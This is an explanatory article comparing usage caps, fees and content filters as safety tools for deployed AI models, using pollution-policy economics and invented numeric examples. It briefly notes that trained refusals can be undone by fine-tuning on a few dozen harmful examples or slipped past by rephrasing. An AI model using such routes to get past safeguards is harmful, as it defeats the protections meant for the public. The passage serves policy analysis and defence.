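# Usage limits and content filters as safety tools for deployed AI models

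## How developers limit use and how they filter it

Companies that offer AI models to the public can reduce the resulting harm in two broad ways, by limiting how much people use a model or by blocking particular uses. Suppose two chatbots run on the same model. One answers any question but allows only five a day. The other has no daily limit but refuses a short list of topics, such as how to make a virus spread more easily. A student revising for an exam would find the five-question chatbot close to useless and would probably never notice the restriction on the other one. Someone who wanted only the virus instructions could get them from the first chatbot within five questions, while the second would refuse to give them.

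The five-question rule is a quantity limit, a rule that restricts how much people can use a model, or how many people can use it, regardless of content. The topic rule is a targeted control, which blocks, changes or reroutes particular requests or answers because of what they contain. Most large developers use both. The two kinds differ in how much they burden harmless users and in how much the developer has to know about each request.

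### Limits on quantity

A rate limit caps how fast a customer can use a model, for example in requests per minute. Developers apply rate limits mainly to the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls a model. OpenAI's documentation page *Rate limits* lists separate limits on requests and on tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), per minute and per day, and whichever limit a customer reaches first applies. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, each customer's allowance refills continuously, so a limit of 60 requests per minute may be enforced as one request per second. A developer can enforce a rate limit with a clock, a counter and a key that identifies the customer, without reading what the customer wrote.

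A usage cap limits total use over a longer period, such as messages per day or tokens per week. The developer has to track use across visits, which requires accounts, and a person with two accounts gets twice the allowance. A session limit restricts the length of a single conversation, measured in turns or minutes. Microsoft put one on its Bing chatbot in 2023. Users can usually get around a session limit by starting a new conversation. Whether that defeats the purpose depends on whether the harm comes from the length of one conversation or from the total time a person spends.

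Restricted access limits the number of people who can use a model by admitting only selected users or organizations. Of the usage limits, it requires developers to know the most about who their users are, and that knowledge is patchy. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed the documentation of four large vendors and found that all of them authenticate accounts and trace requests, which Ansari distinguishes from the full identity checks that regulators require of banks. Because an account doesn't reliably identify a person, any limit meant to apply per person is weaker. OpenAI, for example, sets its API rate limits for organizations and projects, not for individual users, so an app with a million users counts as one customer. OpenAI therefore advises the makers of such apps to set their own daily, weekly or monthly limit for each user to protect against "automated and high-volume misuse".

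### Controls on content

The oldest targeted control is training a model to refuse certain requests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an association of leading AI companies, describes the usual methods: developers train the model on examples of requests it should decline, or reward it during training for answers that people or other AI systems prefer. Because the refusals are part of the model's own behavior, they work without the developer observing how the deployed model is used. However, further training on as few as several dozen harmful examples can undo them, and a rephrased request sometimes gets through. Developers who patch these gaps risk making the model refuse harmless requests too, such as ordinary medical questions.

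A filter, or classifier, is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it scores as dangerous. The developer must have access to the text early enough to stop the answer. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some companies instruct a general language model to act as the filter, and others train a dedicated classifier. A linear probe uses less computing power. It is a very simple classifier that works on the main model's internal activity instead of on the text. Probes add almost no delay, but they may fail on examples unlike those in their training data.

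Filters make two kinds of error: false positives, which are harmless requests they block, and false negatives, which are harmful requests they let through. Developers can change the score at which a filter acts, which reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Many choose a safety margin, meaning that they deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless to miss fewer harmful ones. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it acknowledged that it had tuned the safeguards to be stricter than ideal and that they would sometimes catch benign requests. Error rates vary a good deal by subject and over time.

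Instead of blocking a flagged request, a developer can send it to a less capable model, known as a fallback. Anthropic does this in biology. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the answer comes from Opus 5, which has less biological ability. A user whose request is flagged by mistake then gets a somewhat worse answer instead of no answer. This works only if the developer has a second model that is weak in the dangerous area but still useful.

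An account ban combines a content filter with a usage limit. Content triggers the ban, which then cuts the person's allowance to zero on every subject. To impose one, the developer must keep records that link flagged requests to an account. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and Google for 90, or 60 for certain advanced models, and that some OpenAI customers can opt for no retention. A pattern that takes six months to emerge would be hard to see in such logs.

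### How harm grows with use

Economists call this kind of problem an externality, meaning harm to someone outside the transaction. A fraudster who pays for an AI model weighs the fee against the money they expect to make, but the people who receive the fraudulent emails have no say. The term only loosely fits harm to users, such as a teenager who cannot stop talking to a companion chatbot, though much of the reasoning still applies.

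How much use to allow depends on the marginal value and marginal harm of requests. Marginal value is the benefit of one more request, and it usually falls as use rises because people tend to ask their most important questions first. Marginal harm is the damage that one more request adds. It is the slope of the harm curve, which plots total harm against the amount of use. A well-placed quantity limit stops use at about the point where marginal harm overtakes marginal value. Whether such a point exists, and whether a developer could enforce a limit there, depends on the shape of the curve. Three simple shapes, meant as illustrations rather than measurements, cover most cases.

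Harm may be proportional to use. If each spam message does the same small damage *h*, then *q* messages do total damage *hq*, and halving the volume halves the harm. Because harm rises at a constant rate, no particular amount of use stands out as the place to set a cap. A cap still reduces harm, but it blocks harmless requests at the same rate as harmful ones unless the spammers are also the heaviest users.

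Harm may instead accelerate with use. Suppose it grows with the square of use, as *kq*². The first half-hour of a conversation then causes almost no harm, while the eighth hour causes a great deal. Halving use removes three quarters of the harm, and the user gives up only the use they valued least. This is the most favorable case for a quantity limit, provided the limit applies at the level where harm accelerates. A per-person limit can reduce harm that accelerates within one person's long session, but if harm accelerates across a whole society, as when automated comments swamp a public consultation, the limit fails once enough people join in.

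The remaining shape is a step, where one answer causes the whole harm *D*. Cutting the allowance from 100 questions to 50 achieves nothing against a person who asks the dangerous question first, and a short allowance encourages them to do so. But if a filter already stops most attempts, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the expected harm after *q* attempts is *D*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*q*). With *p* at 1 percent, a person with 1,000 attempts is almost certain to succeed, a person with 500 succeeds about 99 percent of the time, and a person with 50 about 40 percent. A cap can therefore support a filter, but only if it is far tighter than most honest users would accept.

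### Capacity, billing and safety

Most limits AI companies publish have little to do with these curves. The table shows the ordinary API tiers, but not free use or individually negotiated contracts.

| Company and date | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026, from Ansari | 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute | 4,000 requests and up to 10 million input tokens a minute |
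| Anthropic, November 2026, Fable 5.2, from Anthropic | 4,000 requests and 500,000 input tokens a minute; $500 a month | 13,000 requests and 4 million input tokens a minute; $200,000 a month |
| OpenAI, November 2026, Astra, from OpenAI | 5,000 requests and 1 million tokens a minute; $500 a month | 15,000 requests and 40 million tokens a minute; $200,000 a month |

Customers move up these tiers mostly by paying and building up an account history. In the May documentation that Ansari used, OpenAI's five paid tiers required payments of $5, $50, $100, $250 and $1,000. By November OpenAI had three, at $5, $100 and $500. Over the same six months, the limit for Anthropic's lowest listed tier rose from 50 requests a minute to 4,000 for its newest model, although new customers may start in an evaluation tier with lower limits. A limit of 4,000 requests a minute does not stop someone who needs only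 one dangerous answer.

OpenAI gives three reasons for limiting use: to protect against abuse, to give all customers fair access, and to control the load on its servers. Its example of abuse is a malicious actor who floods the API to disrupt the service, which harms OpenAI and its other customers. Anthropic's reasons are to prevent misuse and accidental overspending, manage capacity, and distribute resources fairly. Ansari says rate limits are now used for billing, abuse prevention and capacity allocation, and argues that they could also serve regulators, since changing a customer's quota changes how much computation the customer can run and requires no new infrastructure.

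Gomes (2026), in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, compares a capped consumer subscription to an insurance policy. Every customer pays a fixed premium, usage varies widely and unpredictably, and light users subsidize heavy ones. Gomes cites a subscriber to one of Anthropic's Max plans who ran up about $1,800 in two days when a configuration error sent the usage through a metered account. The plans cost $100 or $200 a month, and the $1,800 is at list prices, which are higher than Anthropic's own costs. The cap protects the seller from the heaviest users, as a policy limit protects an insurer. If a customer's demand would cost the seller *S* and the cap is worth *K*, the seller's cost is the smaller of the two, min(*K*, *S*).

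Gomes distinguishes three arrangements for when a customer reaches the cap: service stops, the customer drops to a cheaper model, or the customer pays a fee for each further unit. The drop to a cheaper model looks to the user just like a safety fallback, but it is triggered by usage volume rather than content.

An outsider can reasonably judge whether a limit is a safety measure by considering the developer's stated reason for it and whether it would remain if computing were free. By this test, Anthropic's limits on Claude Code, its programming assistant, are fairly clearly not safety measures. In May 2026, Anthropic announced a deal for the full capacity of a SpaceX data center, more than 220,000 processors. On the same day, it doubled Claude Code's five-hour usage limits, ended the lower limits at peak hours for individual subscribers and raised API limits for its Opus models. Ars Technica's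 *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, described higher limits for subscribers as the purpose of the deal. Filters are clearly safety measures by the same test, because they use computing power instead of saving it, and Anthropic justifies its biology filter by the possibly catastrophic harm from misuse.

Both parts of the test are necessary. The stated reason alone is weak evidence, because "abuse" can mean an overloaded server. The thought experiment about free computing is not enough either, because a purely commercial cap could remain even if computing cost nothing. *Pricing Access to Dynamic Information Services* (Zhong, 2026) models a seller who maximizes revenue, has no cost per answer and can produce information only at a limited speed, with customers who differ in how urgently they need answers.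 The most profitable policy in this model is to give everyone the same undegraded service and sell different caps at different prices. The low starting limits that Anthropic sets for new customers are the closest thing to a safety measure in the API tiers, since the company says they guard against fraud and abuse while an account has no history.

Fees and paywalls are price instruments, which set a charge and let the quantity of use adjust, as a pollution tax does. Charges per token are the simplest example, and the extra fee above a cap in Gomes's third arrangement is another. A paywall is less precise. It reduces the number of users, but someone who has paid a flat fee can keep making requests at no extra charge until they reach a cap. Anthropic's monthly spend limits are set in dollars but are quantity limits, because service stops at the ceiling. Any charge first deters the requests that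 users value least, which are not necessarily the harmful ones, and a well-funded attacker is among the last to stop.

### Two published classifications

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, was an early attempt to classify these tools. It lists five groups of actions a developer could take if a model proved dangerous after release: restrictions on users, limits on the frequency of access, restrictions on capabilities or features, restrictions on use cases, and shutdown. The groups do not match the division between usage limits and content filters. A cap on the number of end users counts as a frequency limit. Resetting a session after a set number of prompts counts as a capability restriction, like output filters, because it reduces how much earlier material the model can use. Trained refusals fall under the removal of dangerous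 capabilities, though the paper concedes that such training steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to give them.

O'Brien and colleagues choose among tools by reasoning similar to that about harm curves, though they do not use the term. They suggest output filters against the spread of dangerous biological or chemical designs, where a single answer may be enough to cause harm, and frequency limits to slow the production of misinformation, where the harm comes from volume. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a company raises its hourly prompt limit. Autonomous agents, which used to stall several minutes into each hour, become practical, and some users use them to destabilize politics and steal trade secrets. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers with safety-critical uses, such as emergency services, and keeps it for several months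 while it identifies the culprits. The limit serves as a stopgap while the developer knows that something is wrong but cannot yet tell which requests to block.

The Frontier Model Forum also uses five classes: limiting what a model can do, training its behavior, detecting and intercepting misuse, controlling access, and helping outside institutions defend themselves. None is specifically for limiting the volume of use. Access control includes staged release, which limits the number of users at first. It also includes rate limits and time limits on autonomous operation, but these restrict what the model may do inside a closed environment, not what its users may ask.

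The omission makes sense for some of the risks in the report. The Forum covers only weapons information, advanced cyberattacks and dangerous autonomous behavior, and the step-shaped curve fairly describes the risk from weapons information. It less obviously fits cyberattacks, which can involve thousands of requests. The report suggests this in its advice on testing, which notes that many developers give testers higher rate limits than they expect real attackers to have, to get a conservative estimate of the risk.

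## Choosing between prices and quantities when costs are uncertain

A developer that wants people to use a model less can set a limit or charge a fee. Governments face the same choice with pollution, which they can cap or tax. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) showed that the better choice depends on how fast the harm from one more unit of pollution rises as pollution grows, and how fast the cost of avoiding one more unit rises as pollution shrinks. Economists have used this result mainly for environmental policy. The illustration below applies it to AI models, using invented numbers.

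Weitzman's planner has some idea of what cleaner air is worth to society but does not know what each firm would have to spend to produce it. In the AI version, the developer is the planner and users are the firms. A user who cuts back loses the value of the use they give up, which they know much better than the developer does. Weitzman sketched a similar substitution in a footnote on rationing gasoline, where drivers' lost benefit replaces firms' costs. The comparison assumes that the developer weighs users' benefit against harm to everyone, but a real company might prefer whichever fee earned the most.

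If the developer knew everything, a usage cap and a fee would be equivalent. Suppose two hours of use a week were best for a certain user. The developer could cap use at two hours, or set a fee that would lead the user to stop after two hours. Weitzman concludes that any advantage of one tool over the other must come from what the planner does not know.

### A worked example

Let *q* be the hours a person spends with a chatbot each week. The marginal value of use is *A* + θ − *cq*, where *A* is the value per hour that the developer expects at the start of the week and *c* is the rate at which that value falls as hours increase. The surprise θ, which the user knows and the developer does not, has mean zero and variance σ². Marginal harm is *M* + η + *bq*, where *b* is the rate at which harm per hour rises and η is a surprise in the harm, assumed for now to be unrelated to θ.

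Suppose *A* is $20, *M* is $4 and *c* is 2, so each further hour is worth $2 less than the one before. The surprise θ is either +2 or −2 with equal probability, so σ² is 4. If use were free, this person would spend 11 hours with the chatbot in a high-demand week and 9 in a low-demand week.

The best limit, *L*, is where expected marginal value, *A* − *cL*, equals expected marginal harm, *M* + *bL*. This gives *L* = (*A* − *M*)/(*b* + *c*). With a steep harm slope of *b* = 6, the best limit is 2 hours.

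Under a fee, the user continues until the value of another hour falls to the fee. The best fee, $16 an hour in this case, is the one that leads to *L* hours of use on average. Actual use is *L* + θ/*c*, or 3 hours in a high-demand week and 1 in a low-demand week.

A developer who could see θ would choose *L* + θ/(*b* + *c*), which is 2.25 or 1.75 hours. The limit keeps use fixed when demand changes, while the fee lets use change too much because the user ignores the rising harm. The loss from missing the ideal by *d* hours is (*b* + *c*)*d*²/2.

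| | Steep harm, *b* = 6 | Gentle harm, *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best limit | 2 hours | 6.4 hours |
| Best fee | $16 an hour | $7.20 an hour |
| Use under the fee (high or low demand) | 3 or 1 hours | 7.4 or 5.4 hours |
| Ideal use (high or low demand) | 2.25 or 1.75 hours | 7.2 or 5.6 hours |
| Expected loss under the limit | $0.25 | $0.80 |
| Expected loss under the fee | $2.25 | $0.05 |
| Advantage of the fee | −$2.00 | +$0.75 |

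The general formula has two parts. Average use is the same under both tools, but under the fee people use the model more when they value it more, which is worth σ²/(2*c*) on average. Against that, use now swings around its average, and when marginal harm is rising, an extra hour adds more harm than a missing hour removes. That costs *b*σ²/(2*c*²). Subtracting the second from the first gives the advantage of a fee over a limit:

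σ²(*c* − *b*)/(2*c*²)

In the example, the first part is always $1. The second is $3 with steep harm and $0.25 with gentle harm. Weitzman wrote the formula for a desirable good such as clean air, which reverses some of the signs. *Indexed Regulation* (Newell and Pizer, 2008) rewrote it for emissions as the version above.

The formula applies to two of the three harm curves described earlier. When harm is proportional to use, as with spam, *b* is zero and a fee is always better. When total harm is *kq*², marginal harm is 2*kq*, so *b* is 2*k* and a limit is better if 2*k* exceeds *c*. The step-shaped curve, where one answer causes all the harm, has no slope to put into the formula.

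Weitzman pointed out that, for a given *b*, the fee's advantage can never exceed σ²/(8*b*), but its disadvantage grows without bound as *c* approaches zero. A spammer who earns the same profit on every message is close to that extreme. The spammer sends as many messages as possible if the fee is slightly below that profit and none if it is slightly above. Weitzman thought that planners unsure of the slopes would often prefer quantities to avoid very bad mistakes.

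Uncertainty about how strongly users respond to a fee also favors the limit. Weitzman's extension of the model multiplies the second part of the formula by 1 + δ², where δ is the standard deviation of the response divided by its average. If δ is 1, the fee's advantage with gentle harm falls from $0.75 to $0.50.

These results assume that marginal curves are straight lines and that surprises shift a curve up or down without tilting it. *Prices vs. Quantities* treats the straight lines as an approximation near the best limit. *Losses from effluent taxes and quotas under uncertainty* instead uses curved functions derived from data and surprises that multiply the cost rather than add to it. A developer whose harm curve bends sharply would need a similar calculation.

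### When the harm is uncertain too

The surprise in harm, η, does not appear in the formula. Neither a limit nor a fee makes users respond to it, because they decide based on their own value and what they have to pay. If harm turns out worse than expected, use is too high by the same amount on average under both tools. Adar and Griffin (1976), in *Uncertainty and the Choice of Pollution Control Instruments*, found the same for taxes, standards and auctioned pollution rights when only the damage is uncertain. Uncertainty about how dangerous a model is therefore gives its developer a reason to be careful about how strict to be, but no reason yet to prefer a limit to a fee.

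If demand and harm tend to rise together, the fee's advantage falls by cov(θ, η)/*c*, where the covariance measures how closely the two surprises move together. Suppose that in the gentle-harm example η is +0.5 in high-demand weeks and −0.5 in low-demand weeks, which gives a covariance of 1. Ideal use in a high-demand week drops from 7.2 hours to 7, but the user still chooses 7.4 under the fee. The fee's advantage falls from $0.75 to $0.25. If the covariance exceeded 1.5, the limit would be better.

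Weitzman put the term for correlation between uncertain benefits and uncertain costs in a footnote. Stavins (1996), in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, argued that environmental economists had been wrong for two decades to treat uncertainty about benefits as irrelevant, and that with plausible values the correlation can change a recommendation from prices to quantities. Stavins thought a change from quantities to prices was less likely.

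For AI models, the covariance could have either sign. When a harmful use becomes popular, demand and harm per request rise together, as in the surge of Grok images of undressed real people. During exam season, demand rises because students ask more harmless questions, so harm per request probably falls. In that case, a fee would do better than the basic formula suggests, and a fixed limit would turn students away when the model was most useful.

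### Many users and changing rules

A limit that gives everyone the same allowance ignores differences in how much people value further use, while a fee lets the people who value it most use more. Weitzman showed that this favors fees when there are many independent users and harm depends on their total use. In the steep-harm case, if the same demand is divided among *n* users whose surprises are unrelated, the fee's advantage is 1 − 3/*n* dollars, which is −$2 for one user, zero for three, and +$0.70 for ten. Total harm swings much less with more users because one person's unexpectedly heavy use tends to cancel out another's light use.

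If a new feature makes all users want more at the same time, the unexpected changes in their demand don't cancel out, and the group behaves like a single user. For a very large group in this example, the limit is better only if the correlation between users' unexpected changes in demand is above one third.

The calculation suits harms where the total across users matters, such as a flood of automated comments, but not harm that accelerates as one person uses the model more. One user's short session doesn't offset the damage from another's long one, and the single-user formula applies to each user, however many there are.

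Environmental regulators can make quantity limits more efficient by letting firms trade their allowances. Whether trading would help with AI also depends on whether harm accelerates with each person's use or with total use. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that fixed quotas can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. If the benefits of controlling each good are independent, tradable quotas are never the best choice among prices, fixed quotas and tradable quotas. If long sessions with a chatbot harm people, trading would let one heavy user buy the unused hours of ten light users.

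If planners could adjust their instructions continually and producers responded at once, Weitzman's comparison would no longer matter, and planners would have to choose between prices and quantities on other grounds. AI developers are closer to that position than environmental agencies because they can change a limit in a day, as Anthropic did when it doubled Claude Code's allowances. A fee makes such revisions easier because the developer can see changes in demand as changes in use. Under a binding cap, the user in the example spends exactly two hours with the chatbot every week, even if demand changes. The developer would have to look for indirect signs of demand, such as how early in the week people reach the cap.

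### Harm that builds up

Some harm depends on what has accumulated over many years. Warming, for example, depends on the total carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rather than on one year's emissions. Newell and Pizer (1998), in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, extended Weitzman's model to such stocks. If the stock is already large, a year's emissions barely change it, so the last ton emitted that year does about as much harm as the first. This nearly flat marginal harm favors a tax. For greenhouse gases, Newell and Pizer estimated that a tax would bring several times the expected net benefit of a quantity limit.

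An AI harm might work this way if a person's dependence on a chatbot built up over years. An extra hour of use would then matter about as much in one week as in any other, and there would be no obvious level for a weekly cap.

However, the argument requires a large stock. In Newell and Pizer's more general analysis, prices are better whenever the ideal cut in emissions is below about 40 percent, unless the stock is less than twenty times the annual flow or the benefits and costs diverge by more than 10 percent a year. Because chatbots have been widely used for only a few years, few of the resulting harms can have accumulated to twenty times their annual flow.

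The case for a fee also weakens when surprises in demand last longer. If demand is above expectations one week and below them the next, the differences mostly cancel in the stock. If the same surprise persists for 100 weeks and nothing decays, the variance of the accumulated excess is 100 times what it would be with unrelated weekly surprises. Berreby, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Prices versus Quantities Revisited*, also found that in a model of two economies sharing a stock pollutant, lasting cost shocks shift marginal costs and marginal damages together, and these joint shifts matter as much to the ranking of prices and quantities as the slopes do. Stavins's correlation can thus arise from persistence alone.

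### Allowances, overage fees and rising charges

A developer can also combine the two tools. In *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, Roberts and Spence (1976) proposed that firms hold licenses for a fixed amount of pollution and pay a charge if they exceed it. In the gentle-harm example, suppose the user gets 5.6 free hours a week and pays $7.60 for each additional hour. In a low-demand week, another hour is worth only $6.80 once the allowance runs out, so the user stops. In a high-demand week, it is still worth $10.80, so the user buys another 1.6 hours. Both totals match the ideal amounts in the table. The match is exact only because demand in the example has two possible values. With more values, a single price step could only approximate the rising harm.

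Newell and Pizer, writing about environmental policy, thought these combinations were better but noted that they were rarely, if ever, used. Such combinations are common in AI subscriptions. Gomes's third arrangement, in which the customer pays for each unit above the cap, has the same form. But sellers set those fees for commercial reasons, and a fee based on harm could be much higher or lower.

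With enough steps, the overage fee becomes a charge that rises continuously with use. In *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, Kaplow and Shavell (2002) objected that Weitzman's argument for quantity limits works only if the government must charge the same rate for every unit even though harm per unit varies. They argued that a tax equal to the harm at each level of pollution would be better than any limit. For the steep-harm chatbot, this charge would be 4*q* + 3*q*² dollars, or $7 for one hour, $20 for two and $39 for three. The user would then weigh the value of each further hour against its expected harm and choose 2.25 or 1.75 hours, the ideal amount in each case. When the harm is uncertain, Kaplow and Shavell would set the charge equal to expected harm.

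Weitzman considered rules like this but left them out, arguing that complicated instructions are expensive to draw up and hard to understand. That reason is weaker for AI companies, which already meter and bill their API customers by the token. A more serious problem with a fee that rises with use is that users can split their use between accounts, as they can under a cap. If the first hour costs $7 and the second $13, two hours cost $20 on one account but $14 split evenly between two. A flat hourly fee comes to the same total however many accounts a person opens.

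A rising charge is also harder to design when harm depends on everyone's total use, because one user's usage doesn't show how much harm the next hour will do. Kaplow and Shavell instead propose a common rate that regulators adjust when they learn it differs from marginal harm. Kaplow (2010) adds in *Taxes, Permits, and Climate Change* that a permit scheme with an adjustable quantity could produce the same price as a nonlinear tax. If regulators can make the rules as elaborate as they like, there is little difference between controlling prices and controlling quantities.

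### Choosing without reliable probabilities

Using Weitzman's formula requires estimating a variance. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty*, asks what a regulator should do if the evidence doesn't support any single probability distribution. Hill takes all the distributions consistent with the evidence and judges each policy by its highest expected total cost across them. If the evidence supports only one distribution, this gives Weitzman's result.

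At the other extreme, the regulator knows which cost curves are possible but nothing about their probabilities. The best quantity limit is always at least as good as the best tax in this case. For example, when one possible cost curve lies above all the others, the regulator chooses the limit that would be ideal for that curve. If that curve is the true one, no tax can do better. If another curve is true, the limit costs less than the regulator feared, but a tax may do worse because it lets the quantity change. Hill proves that the limit is strictly better when the evidence gives no specific information about the slope of marginal cost. Between the two extremes, the better choice depends on whether ordinary risk or uncertainty about the probabilities is larger.

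Unlike Newell and Pizer, Hill favors permits for climate policy, because the latest report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, as Hill reads it, gives rough upper and lower bounds on the marginal cost of cutting emissions but almost no information about its slope. The disagreement is mostly about how much people know. A developer may well know about as little as Hill assumes when it launches a new kind of product, and closer to what Weitzman assumes after a year of billing data.

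Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, keeps this caution but, like Kaplow and Shavell, lets the regulator use any schedule of charges. The regulator knows how much people want to consume and the average harm per unit, but not which consumers cause the harm, and so judges each schedule by how it performs under the worst possible distribution of harm. The best policy for a harmful good is a ceiling on each person's consumption, with no extra charge below it, while for a beneficial good, such as a vaccine, it is a floor.

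Suppose nine people use a chatbot for one hour a week and a tenth uses it for ten. Averaged across the ten people, an hour of use does $1 of harm. If everyone's use is equally harmful, their 19 hours do $19 of harm. In the worst case, only the tenth person's use is harmful. The average across people is still $1, so each of that person's hours does $10 of harm and the total is $100. Charging the other nine would reduce their use without reducing the worst-case harm. A cap of four hours a week would reduce that harm to $40 without affecting the nine.

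If the regulator knows that heavier consumers tend to do less harm per unit, the worst case in the example is impossible, and the best policy is a flat tax equal to the average harm. If heavier consumers tend to do more harm per unit, or if the regulator doesn't know which is true, the ceiling remains best.

Kang offers this as a reply to Kaplow and Shavell. Their ideal tax requires the regulator to know how harm varies with consumption, and a regulator without that knowledge would choose a ceiling even when free to choose any tax. In a supplement, Kang applies the same reasoning to Weitzman's original problem, assuming that each unit of pollution avoided brings the same expected benefit. Under that assumption *b* is zero, so Weitzman's formula would recommend a price. Kang's regulator instead fixes the quantity, because the surprises in cost and benefit might be correlated in the most damaging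 way, an extreme case of Stavins's covariance.

The reply works only if one accepts the worst case as the standard. Kang says the result for Weitzman's problem offers limited guidance on what regulators should do, because it describes what a regulator with little information and that goal would choose. Concentrated harm is realistic in some markets. Kang cites research showing that 8 percent of drinkers in the United States consume 51 percent of the alcohol, and other work suggesting that harm rises steeply with consumption. But the heaviest users of an AI model may be software companies running routine tasks. Kang's theorem implies that a developer with good evidence that harm per request falls with volume should charge a fee.

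### Why a filter is not a price

The closest equivalent to a content filter in environmental law is a standard for emissions per unit of output. When the United States phased lead out of gasoline, regulators limited the grams of lead in each gallon, but total lead still depended on how many gallons refiners produced. A filter similarly reduces the average harm per request without limiting the number of requests. Because it also imposes no charge, it is neither a price nor a quantity in Weitzman's sense.

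Newell and Pizer's *Indexed Regulation* compares such standards with fixed limits and taxes. They treat a standard as a quantity limit that rises and falls in proportion to output. This improves on a fixed limit if output is a good guide to the ideal total, but if output varies too much, the limit moves too far. Roughly speaking, a standard that adjusts by twice the right amount is no better than a fixed limit, and one that adjusts by more is worse. When they applied this test to carbon dioxide limits tied to national income in 19 high-emitting countries, a proportional limit did better in some and a fixed limit in others.

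The ranking therefore depends on how closely output tracks the ideal total. Weitzman's formula leaves this out, so it can rank a fee against a cap but not a cap against a filter. The comparison with lead is also imperfect, because a laboratory can measure the lead in a gallon of gasoline, while a filter can only estimate which requests are harmful. Comparing a filter with a cap therefore has to include how often the filter is wrong.

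## When a cap beats a filter

Filters and caps both block some harmless requests, filters by mistake and caps by design. Which one hinders users more for the same reduction in harm depends mainly on how accurate the filter is. The illustrative model below uses invented numbers to show how inaccurate a filter would have to be before a cap became the better choice.

### A million requests

Suppose people send a chatbot 1,000,000 requests a month, of which 100 are harmful, and every harmful request does the same damage. A filter blocks 95 of the 100 harmful requests and 0.5 percent of the harmless ones, or about 5,000. About 98 percent of the requests it blocks are harmless. But if the harmless requests it blocks are worth as much to users as the average one, users lose only 0.5 percent of the value they get from the chatbot.

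A uniform cap, which cuts all kinds of use by the same share, has to reduce total use by 95 percent to stop as many harmful requests as the filter. How much value users lose depends on which requests they give up. Suppose that when requests are ranked by value, their value falls in a straight line from *v* for the most valuable to zero for the least valuable one people send when use is free. If users drop their least valuable requests first, a cut of share *x* removes requests worth *xv*/2 on average, compared with *v*/2 for all requests, so users lose a share *x*² of the total value.

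| Harmful requests stopped, out of 100 | Value users lose under a uniform cap |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 50 | 25% |
| 95 | 90% |

The right-hand column also gives the false positive rate at which a filter would be no better than a cap. A filter that catches a share *s* of harmful requests and blocks a share *f* of harmless ones takes less from users than an equally effective cap if *f* is below *s*². The filter in the example would have to block 90 percent of harmless requests before a cap was as good. A filter that blocked requests at random would have *f* equal to *s* and would always be worse than a cap, because a cap lets users choose which requests to give up.

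The straight-line assumption matters little for cuts this deep. If a few requests were worth far more than the rest, so that users lost *x*⁴ of the value instead of *x*² when a fraction *x* of use was cut, a 95 percent cut would still lose them 81 percent. The model's other assumption, that harmful requests fall in proportion to use, favors the cap, because a fraudster with a small allowance would probably give up idle questions before fraud.

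How much protection is justified depends on the size of the harm. Let *V* be the chatbot's total value to its users and *H* the damage that all 100 harmful requests would do. A filter alone beats any uniform cap alone if *H* is between about 0.5 percent of *V* and 20 times *V*. Below that range, the value lost to false positives exceeds the harm the filter prevents. Above it, the five harmful requests the filter misses do more damage than the chatbot's total value, so shutting the model down is better than relying on the filter.

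A developer can also use a cap and a filter together. Without a filter, the best cut in use is *H*/(2*V*), or 25 percent if the harm is half the value. With the filter, only five harmful requests remain, and the best cut falls to a little over 1 percent. A good filter therefore removes most of the need for a cap unless the remaining harm is very large. If *H* is 20 times *V*, the best policy is the filter plus a cut of about half.

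### Limits on output in environmental policy

Environmental economists have compared similar rules for factories. In *The Effects on Production and Profits of Different Forms of Pollution Control*, Helfand (1988) considered a firm that can pollute less by producing less or by using more of an input that reduces pollution. Helfand compared limits on total pollution, on pollution per unit of output or input, on output, and on the polluting input, as well as a required minimum of the pollution-reducing input. Helfand set every rule to reach the same level of pollution.

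A limit on total pollution left the firm with the highest profit, because the firm could choose the cheapest way to comply. A limit on output reduced production the most, because it gave the firm no reason to clean up. Requiring cleaning equipment left production the highest. A usage cap resembles the output limit, and a required filter resembles the cleaning equipment. This reasoning favors a limit on total harm over either, but nobody can measure a chatbot's total harm well enough to enforce one.

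Helfand could not say in general whether the output limit or the required equipment left higher profits. The filter's advantage in the model therefore comes from its assumed accuracy, not from a general rule about standards. Helfand cites estimates by Vinod Thomas that suggest the difference between standards can be large. In the steel industry, restricting a polluting fuel cost about 30 percent of the value of output, while the other rules cost about 1 to 1.4 percent.

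A government that regulates many developers has a further reason to avoid a single fixed limit. The thesis *Standards versus standards* found that a limit on total emissions works better when firms are similar, and a limit on pollution per unit of output works better when they differ greatly. AI developers range from start-ups to companies with a billion users, so a limit on harmful answers per million requests would probably suit them better than the same cap on total harmful answers for every company.

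### Conditions that favor a cap

In the model, harm comes from particular requests, and a filter can recognize most of them. Caps do better when these assumptions fail.

Harm may rise faster than the number of harmful requests. If it rises with the square of that number, a cap that cuts requests by 10 percent removes 19 percent of the harm. The filter still does better, because the five harmful requests it misses do only a quarter of one percent of the original harm. A cap can beat the filter when harm rises with the square of total use, including requests that are harmless on their own, as when automated comments swamp a public consultation. The filter blocks only about 5,000 requests in a million, which then reduces harm by 1 percent. A cap that cuts use by 30 percent reduces harm by 51 percent, though users lose 9 percent of the value.

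A per-person cap can also work well if a few heavy users cause the harm, as in Kang's worst case. Suppose the 100 harmful requests come from ten accounts that send 5,000 requests each, while everyone else sends fewer than 100. A cap of 250 requests per account stops about 95 of the harmful requests and reduces total use by less than 5 percent, without affecting anyone else. But if 90 software companies also send 5,000 requests each, the same cap blocks 427,500 of their requests. The cap works well only if harmful users tend to be heavy users and few other users are.

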